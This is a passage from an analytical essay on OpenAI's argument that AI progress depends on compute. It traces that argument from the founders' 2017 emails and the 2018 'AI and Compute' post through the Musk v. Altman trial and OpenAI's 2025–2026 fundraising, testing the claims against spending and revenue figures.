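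Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and it seems to have done so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the September 2026 model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The *New York Times* estimate of the model's training compute is about twice Grok 4's, and Grok 4 had probably cost slightly more to train than GPT-4.5.

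### Longer reasoning at inference

The other new use of compute comes after training, when the model generates an answer. The compute needed grows with the answer's length, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 20 times as much as 500. The model can use the extra tokens to break a problem into steps, find mistakes and try another approach.

A developer can also run the model many times and combine the answers. OpenAI reported three results for o1 on the 2024 AIME:

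| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 74% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a trained scoring program | 93% |

The first nine points required 64 times as many answers. The remaining ten required roughly another 16-fold increase and a better way to choose among the answers.

The value of a good check was even clearer in programming. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points by using tests and a scoring program to choose what to submit. Choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the competition's judging then identified the correct programs.

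A developer can spread the large, one-time cost of training over all its users, but reasoning at inference adds to the cost of every answer. Using more inference compute therefore has to make each answer worth more to the person who pays for it.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods reduce compute needs roughly tenfold, although the reduction varies by test. A speaker from OpenAI, quoted in *o4*, a page on the site LifeArchitect, said that o1 turned a model of GPT-4's scale into one with the "effective compute" of a GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, so a GPT-7 would use about a million times as much as GPT-4. A gain that large might hold for a few mathematics problems, but it isn't a reasonable estimate for ability in general.

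### Beyond checkable answers

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that AI improves fastest on tasks it can practise. To practise a task, an AI must be able to restart it, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Progress on other tasks depends on weaker methods, such as imitation, or on skills carrying over from the practised tasks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how much carries over. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another trained on open-ended conversation, and a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, scored its replies.

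| Test | Before training | Checked mathematics | Scored conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation considerably, but its scores stayed well below those achieved by training on conversation directly. Training on more problems with checkable answers did not close the gap. An earlier model, trained on 46 times as many such problems, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests.

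Training on conversation, by contrast, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without a fixed correct answer if the reward model is good enough. The experiment used small models and little training, and another language model judged the conversations, so it can't show where the limit lies for the largest systems.

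OpenAI's own comparisons are also mixed. Human trainers strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. OpenAI reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. The improvement was especially clear in programming, business and consulting, and generating creative ideas, which suggests that the gains extended beyond problems with a single correct answer.

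### What the largest training run leaves out

OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted the compute in one final training run. Epoch AI has estimated how small a part of OpenAI's spending such runs had become by 2024:

| Use of compute | Estimated cost in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research and development | about $4.5 billion |
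| Running models for users | $1.8 billion |

The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting the hardware. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of each range give roughly $400 million, so this model accounts for most of the first row.

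Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before selling shares: 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various sizes, machine-generated training data and models that the companies never released.

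The figure for OpenAI is uncertain because the documents included projections for the last months of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over two years. If the period was four years, total research and development compute would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7% of it.

The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently, final runs would account for about 17% of the operations, and most of the compute would still have gone to other work.

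OpenAI's 2018 post gave no such breakdown, so the change since then is hard to measure. But newer methods have clearly moved some compute outside the final training run. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Generating a long answer to a hard question also uses compute that training totals don't include.

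The compute used in final training runs can fall while total compute spending rises. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, including the cost of serving users, at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 total. A graph like the 2018 one would have shown a pause in 2025, although OpenAI was buying more compute than ever.

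## How the need for compute became the case for outside investment, 2017–2023

The compute-centric theory implies that an organisation that wants to build AGI must raise capital for computers. OpenAI's leaders were saying this to each other by the summer of 2017, ten months before "AI and Compute" came out. The evidence comes from emails and messages that became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from a purely nonprofit structure.

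OpenAI chose and published some of these emails to argue its side. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) arranged them under headings critical of Musk and blacked out some passages. The court released others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two sets and marks the emails that OpenAI published. Because the combined set is still only part of the correspondence, it is good evidence of what the founders wrote on a particular date, but not of how often they wrote the opposite.

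### From key ideas to big computers

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He expected talented people to produce those ideas. He wrote that large computer clusters were well worth having but less important, and that he couldn't tell whether existing computers were too slow.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. In an email update for Musk, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, though this figure was a judgement and he gave no calculation for it. Large clusters had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once. In his view, this was a minor advantage, so a university could still compete with Google. But researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips and run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. The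 smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive was therefore 10 to 100 times larger than before.

OpenAI's Dota 2 project made the need for compute urgent. Each experiment on the simple one-on-one game already used over 1,000 processor cores, and the five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

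A month later, Sutskever turned this into a plan for the whole organisation. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected them to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He didn't explain this figure in his email. OpenAI later wrote that the founders had begun calculating how much compute AGI might need, but did not include the calculation.

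Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep its details in mind and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits which models they can explore. He compared AI to particle physics, where no amount of cleverness can make up for an accelerator that is too small.

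He still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. But he now expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware. His evidence was that neural networks, an old and simple idea, had started working when computers became fast enough. This shows that slow computers can hold back a good idea, but not that more computing power will lead people to the ideas they lack. In the same email, he described OpenAI as short of "smart people trying out ideas" and asked for more staff.

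### How the 2017 forecasts turned out

Sutskever's July email made unusually specific predictions:

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware gets ten times faster each year for four to five years | 2021–2022 | Performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still unsolved |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Happened, but years late |
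| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | In 2024 a version of o1 still needed 10,000 submissions per problem for an Olympiad gold medal |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT came out in late 2022 |
| A real chance of AGI from an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | OpenAI announced no such result |
| Researchers find that algorithm | Two to four years later | OpenAI had not announced AGI by the end of 2025 |
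| AGI takes less than $10 billion of hardware | No date | OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone |

The hardware forecast was the least accurate. A tenfold improvement each year would have made hardware 100,000 times faster in five years, while a 1.5-fold improvement each year makes it less than eight times faster. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020, even with more chips and longer training.

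Sutskever correctly predicted in this email that much more compute would lead to convincing chatbots and strong programming systems. But he expected both sooner than they came, and he expected AGI to cost much less than OpenAI's later spending suggests. His short-term forecasts were mixed too. OpenAI's program beat top Dota players one-on-one in August 2017, about a month later than he had predicted. He also promised that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples (images altered to fool a neural network) by the end of that month, but researchers are still working on them.

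He expected AGI to come from agents competing with each other in simulations, and he did not mention language models. OpenAI later used most of its compute for language models, so the argument for buying computers lasted longer than the method they were meant for. That may be a strength of the argument, since large computers are useful for many methods. It also made the argument hard to test in 2017, because it would not have been disproved if any one method had failed.

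### Looking for money before the analysis came out

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Greg Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed a for-profit that, from 2018, would combine AI research and hardware, followed at an unknown date by a government project. In August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison with Musk, noted that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

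Talks with Musk broke down in September over who would control the company, and the founders went back to seeking donations. Zilis wrote in a note that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions but was unsure about more. The note comes from the court's documents, not from OpenAI's selection. It complicates OpenAI's later account, in which all the founders knew they needed billions a year and thought a nonprofit could not raise that much. Hundreds of millions would have paid for several years of work at OpenAI's 2017 size, but not for $10 billion of hardware.

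The shortage was also less immediate than the later account suggests. In his private journal in November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Musk's lawyers quoted parts of the journal, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer passages in reply. OpenAI received $49.9 million in donations in 2018, a third of Brockman's upper limit. That December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. The founders wanted capital mainly for computers they expected to need later.

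In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Zilis described it as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". Members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns, and Musk withdrew his support because he thought the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. By 25 March, Altman was planning to raise money from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. A month later he wanted to begin the first round within four to six weeks.

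OpenAI published "AI and Compute" on 16 May 2018. By then its leaders had believed for at least ten months that they needed far more hardware, and they were already designing a capped investment to pay for it. The analysis therefore can't have been why they decided to look for investors, though it could help them persuade other people.

An earlier, private version of the analysis might have persuaded OpenAI's founders that a nonprofit could not keep up. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020 that Brockman and others began drafting a plan for AGI in March 2017. She wrote that as they studied the field, they noticed that the compute behind other laboratories' breakthroughs was doubling every 3.4 months, and concluded that a nonprofit could not match that pace. They can't have had that exact figure in March 2017, because OpenAI fitted it to data that included AlphaGo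 Zero, which came out in October. But Sutskever forecast in July that hardware would get ten times faster every year, which amounts to a doubling every 3.6 months, so the founders may already have had a similar rate in mind. OpenAI dates its change of view to early 2017, but the first request for much more compute in the published emails is from June.

### What Brockman told Congress

In the 2018 post, OpenAI wrote cautiously that it saw "multiple reasons to believe that the trend in the graph could continue", and it advised preparing for much more capable systems only "as long as this trend continues".

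Brockman was less careful six weeks later. His written testimony to two House subcommittees cited the study and added, "We expect this trend to continue." It predicted "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years, but did not say they would be as fast as before. His spoken testimony on 26 June implied that they would be. According to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he described the doubling every three and a half months and then said "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He said this would need only proven hardware technologies.

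He illustrated the growth with a phone battery that lasts a day. If battery life had grown as fast as training compute since 2012, he said, the battery would now last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million. The first number is the 300,000-fold increase expressed in days. The second needs another increase of more than 100,000-fold, which is about what doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives:

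2^(60/3.5) ≈ 145,000

The comparison therefore assumed that the full pace would continue until mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest known training run before that date, used about 130 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or about 4,000 times at the top of Epoch AI's range. Lyzhov's estimates show that the forecast was already failing by 2021.

Brockman used the trend to argue to Congress that AGI might arrive sooner than people expected. He recommended that the government measure AI progress and prepare for international coordination, but he did not use the trend to ask for money. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he disagreed with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose chief scientist, Tim Persons, had just told the hearing that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. Brockman answered that compute was growing by about ten orders of magnitude in all. He said this did not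 mean AGI would come soon, only that nobody could rule it out. Persons replied that many experts were mildly sceptical, partly because people have not defined intelligence well enough to copy it.

Brockman also wrote that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks on AI progress". At the time, OpenAI was arranging outside investment because it considered compute a serious bottleneck for itself. Both can be true, since compute may be plentiful for those who can pay for it. But Brockman did not tell members of Congress in his testimony that OpenAI was planning to change its structure to pay for compute.

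### OpenAI LP

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board that could take money from investors and give employees a stake in its success. OpenAI explained that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power, in addition to new algorithms, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned, which would cost billions of dollars.

In an archived copy of OpenAI's announcement, the words "computational power" link to "AI and Compute". Other links in the same sentence lead to OpenAI's posts about its Dota system and GPT-2. The link to "AI and Compute" is the clearest documented connection between the 2018 analysis and OpenAI's fundraising, because the announcement cites the analysis to support its main reason for raising capital.

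"AI and Compute" was weak evidence that more computing power brings AI progress. OpenAI had chosen results for its graph partly because they used a lot of compute, so the graph can't show that the most impressive systems tend to use the most. Even if they do, the reason may be that developers give the most compute to the projects they already find most promising.

A draft that Altman had sent Musk five days before the announcement gave a different reason. It said OpenAI had needed to grow faster because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field", an argument about competitors' spending. In the final version, OpenAI replaced this with its own experience of building AI systems and cut an admission that it had not been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit. The draft's wording is closer to what the founders had been telling each other since 2017.

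OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. It called this "commensurate with the risks" and expected lower caps in later rounds. An investor who would either lose everything or reach the cap would need at least a 1% chance of reaching it to break even on average. OpenAI gave no estimate of its chances. Altman told Musk that the investors, led by Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, understood that they should never expect a profit.

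Such a high cap only makes sense if the payoff could be enormous, which is the third claim of the compute-centric theory. OpenAI had no products to support that claim. It wrote that it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. The draft had allowed some earlier revenue, such as from licensing its technology, but OpenAI removed that exception before publication and then agreed to a licensing arrangement four months later.

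### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft received a "significant but not majority" stake and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, a right it had not yet used. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

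Altman stressed that Microsoft's investment was cash, not cloud computing credit, according to *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019). But Brockman said at the same event that OpenAI would run its projects exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so some of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft was therefore an unusual judge of the compute argument, because if OpenAI was right that it needed vast amounts of compute, Microsoft would gain a very large customer as well as a stake in the results. OpenAI gained access to hardware without having to build its own data centres.

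O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, uses testimony from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to describe how OpenAI made its case. OpenAI told Microsoft that it needed more data and computing resources, and that its systems would become far more powerful if it got them. Scott said most people at Microsoft were very sceptical. Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, so its decision to invest doesn't show that it fully accepted OpenAI's argument.

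By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The first $1 billion came six months before the 2020 scaling laws, and the other $12 billion followed in 2021 and 2023. The laws therefore can't have been part of the published case for OpenAI LP or for Microsoft's first investment. They could have influenced the later investments, since they provided a measured relation between compute and a model's error, which the earlier argument had lacked.

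There is good evidence that the scaling laws influenced how OpenAI spent its money. Its researchers used them to help choose the size of GPT-3, and used a later version to predict GPT-4's loss. Evidence that the laws influenced Microsoft is much harder to find. The published correspondence stops in March 2019, apart from a few text messages from 2022, and Scott reportedly described OpenAI's request for more data and compute without mentioning a scaling curve. By 2023 Microsoft also had simpler evidence in what GPT-3 could do and how many people used ChatGPT. The laws may have made large training runs look less risky to OpenAI's leaders, who then showed investors the finished models.

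### Other reasons to become a company

OpenAI's founders worried about Google before they worried about compute. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That November, Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

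Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600. The cluster he asked for would still have been one-twentieth the size of Google's. How much a lab must spend to keep up with a rival depends on what the rival buys, even if AGI itself would take less. Musk reasoned this way in December 2018, when he said that without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind was zero, and told the founders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

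In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, also argued that OpenAI needed more compute, but he proposed attaching the lab to Tesla and paying for the computers with car sales. He suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient, and he thought OpenAI's funding could never match Google's. He warned that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions, and that building a product would distract it from research. By then, OpenAI's founders had considered donations, a token sale, a for-profit company and a government project. The need for compute could justify any option that raised enough money, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose private investors.

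Salaries help to explain that choice. In early 2016 OpenAI offered new researchers $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus, while Brockman had heard of a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year to one of its staff. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp" (compensation). Unlike a nonprofit, a company can offer employees shares, and the 2019 announcement listed attracting staff as one of its aims. Salaries were an important issue alongside computing power, since cloud computing made up only about a quarter of OpenAI's spending in 2017.

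Musk wanted a majority of the planned for-profit's shares, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever refused because they feared he could end up with sole control of AGI. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. These disagreements explain why the for-profit did not begin in 2017 and why Musk was not part of it in 2019, but not why all four men had been willing to create one.

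The role of personal gain is harder to assess. In a 2017 journal entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* notes that Sutskever's holding complicates his position as a witness. In September 2017, he and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They were explaining why they had not resisted Musk's demand for control sooner, but the admission shows that they were thinking about money during the negotiations.

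The need for compute was real. Sutskever asked for more hardware in an internal update a month before the founders began discussing a for-profit, and OpenAI later spent enormous sums on compute. That need explains why OpenAI sought far more money than donors were giving, and the wish to compete with Google, keep its researchers and share in the profits helps explain why it turned to investors.

### Musk v. Altman

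Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had donated about $38 million. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any single person to control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

Sutskever told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", because the brain is a big computer, with 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. When the judge asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, he compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat. According to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026), he added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." He said that donations had brought "reasonable success" but that the founders had agreed that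 a for-profit was the way forward.

He states the fourth claim of the theory very simply in his testimony, but the testimony is weaker evidence than his emails. He gave it nine years later, after the approach had succeeded, and he owned a large stake in the company. The comparison with the brain also can't show how much compute AGI needs, because the estimates of the brain's computing power that Carey collected differ so widely.

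Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). This is an increase of about 1,700 times in nine years, or a doubling every ten months. The 2026 figure includes the cost of running models for users, a cost that hardly existed in 2017, so the increase is a poor measure of how fast research costs grew.

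The 2017 figure of $30 million is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's accounts, which show $7.9 million for cloud computing. $30 million would have been nearly everything OpenAI spent that year. Brockman may have included computers that OpenAI bought, or counted discounted computing at full price. In September 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, which alone would come to $20 million a year at list price. Starting from $7.9 million, the increase to 2026 is about 6,300-fold.

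On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury's finding covered both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

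The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune reported that she said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or had needed private investors to pay for its computers.

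## The compute argument in OpenAI's fundraising, 2025–2026

OpenAI had no products when it first sought billions of dollars from investors in 2019. By early 2025 it had been selling ChatGPT for about two years, and Sam Altman could make an argument about returns. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* makes three claims about the economics of AI. First, a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. Second, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Third, the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows by a larger factor at each step. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop in the near future.

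### Why the case rests on value

The logarithm of resources rises by the same amount every time the resources grow tenfold. If a $100 million model scores 0 on some scale of intelligence, and every tenfold increase in spending adds one point, then the first point costs an extra $0.9 billion, the next $9 billion, then $90 billion and $900 billion. If every point were worth the same amount, a sensible investor would stop early.

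The table shows three invented ways value could rise instead. In each, the $100 million model is worth exactly what it cost. All figures except the score are in billions of dollars.

| Spending | Score | Value if each point triples it | Value if each point multiplies it by 10 | Value if successive points multiply it by 2, 8, 32 and 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
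| 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8.1 | 1,000 | 6,554 |

Exponential growth in value may not be enough to cover the spending. If value triples with each point, a $1 trillion model is worth only $8.1 billion, because spending grows much faster. In the last column, value grows super-exponentially and overtakes spending, but only at the final step. A developer who stopped at $100 billion would have lost about half the money. Altman could therefore be right about value in the long run, and the next model could still be a bad investment.

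Altman gave no measurement of value, and scaling laws can't provide one because they relate compute to loss. They give some support to his claim about the logarithm. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, the negative logarithm of the loss rises by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in compute, so the claim holds if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of the loss. They give less support to his statement that developers can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains, because the loss in DeepMind's law levels off as it approaches a floor, and researchers have tested scaling laws only over limited ranges.

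Intelligence has no natural unit either, so stretching or compressing its scale can turn super-exponential growth in value into ordinary growth without changing anything in the world. An investor instead needs to know whether value grows faster than spending.

Falling prices make that harder to achieve. If the price of a given level of AI drops tenfold in a year, customers have to use more than ten times as much of it for revenue to grow. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use. He also compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. The comparison is awkward for a company raising capital, because its investors' returns come from the value it keeps.

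### Friar's three points

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published in January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer compared the company's computing capacity, in gigawatts of electrical power, with its annualized revenue (Friar, 2026). Annualized revenue is the total a company would take in over a year if its recent sales continued.

| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
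|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought faster growth. If she is right, these figures would be the first direct evidence that the improvement is worth its cost.

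Revenue rose almost exactly in proportion to capacity, with no clear sign of the faster growth that Altman's argument depends on. From the first year to the last, revenue grew as capacity to the power 1.02, but this exponent is uncertain because the figures are rounded. A capacity listed as 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and that alone means the exponent could be anywhere from 0.91 (diminishing returns) to 1.14 (increasing returns).

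Any two quantities that triple every year will line up this well, even if they are unrelated. OpenAI's compute and revenue are related, but either can drive the other. OpenAI uses compute to serve paying customers as well as to train models, so it has to rent more chips when more people subscribe. In February 2026, it arranged to use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for inference (running models) and 2 gigawatts for training. The correlation therefore doesn't show that adding compute will raise revenue.

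Friar's claim about lost growth would be right if OpenAI had been too short of chips to serve everyone willing to pay. But any such shortage was partly OpenAI's choice, because it could have moved some chips from research to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more in 2024 on compute for research and development than on running models for users.

Gigawatts also measure only electrical power. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the number of operations OpenAI could perform almost certainly grew faster than its revenue.

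The autumn of 2026 was a better test. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The newspaper's sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. A shortage of chips would not explain why customers disliked the new model. OpenAI has not published a matching capacity figure for 2026, but weak demand seems to have limited revenue more than computing capacity did in those two months.

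### The flywheel

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its business as a flywheel in which more compute produces more intelligent models, which make better products. It said better products bring faster adoption, more revenue and more cash, which it spends on more compute. Friar had described a similar cycle in January.

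The flywheel argument adds revenue to the theory that more computing power brings AI progress. Better AI brings in revenue, which eventually pays for more computers, so investors only have to speed up the cycle.

A loop like this can pay for itself only if each round brings in at least as much as it uses up. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, so revenue covered 38 cents of each dollar spent. Friar's figure is higher because it is annualized from the latest and best months, while the $13 billion covers the whole year. A fairer comparison would allow for delay, since some of the 2025 spending went into models that OpenAI sold in 2026. Its expected 2026 revenue of about $36 billion is slightly more than it spent in 2025, but OpenAI also had to pay to serve its 2026 customers,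 and it still needed outside money.

Each link can also fail on its own. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that as models improve, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability". If that is true, more compute does less to improve the product. GPT-6.2 seems to be an example. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Altman called the model very smart but admitted that the company had much to do to make it easier to use and work with.

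Adoption does not always bring much revenue either. In March ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in 18 paid. Serving the rest also takes compute. OpenAI reached 100 million paying users in December and had begun to earn money from the others through advertising. Huxiu puts annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, about 6% of the total.

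Much of the money in the March round came from OpenAI's own suppliers. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, together 90% of the round. Amazon rents OpenAI cloud computing, Nvidia sells it chips and SoftBank is a partner in its data centres. Like Microsoft in 2019, they could expect some of the money to come back to them as payment. The total also included $35 billion from Amazon that OpenAI might never receive, because it depended on conditions such as OpenAI going public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

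### Cheaper intelligence instead of more

By summer Friar was writing less about the amount of compute and more about how much OpenAI could get out of it. In January she had called compute "the scarcest resource in AI". On 31 July she began OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) by writing that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large". OpenAI had just cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%.

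Friar proposed judging models by the cost of a successful outcome, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a better one costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. Both average $5 per success. If checking each attempt also takes $5 of someone's time, the cheap model costs $30 per success and the better one $11.25. This is a more concrete argument for capable models than Altman's, because a customer can measure every number in it.

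Some of her evidence suggests that OpenAI could make progress without a larger training run. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after changes to how it kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context. The model was the same, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol had also helped OpenAI's engineers cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20%.

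In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported that Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, delivered more peak throughput per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public comparison. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it lowers the cost of serving customers but does not directly help with training.

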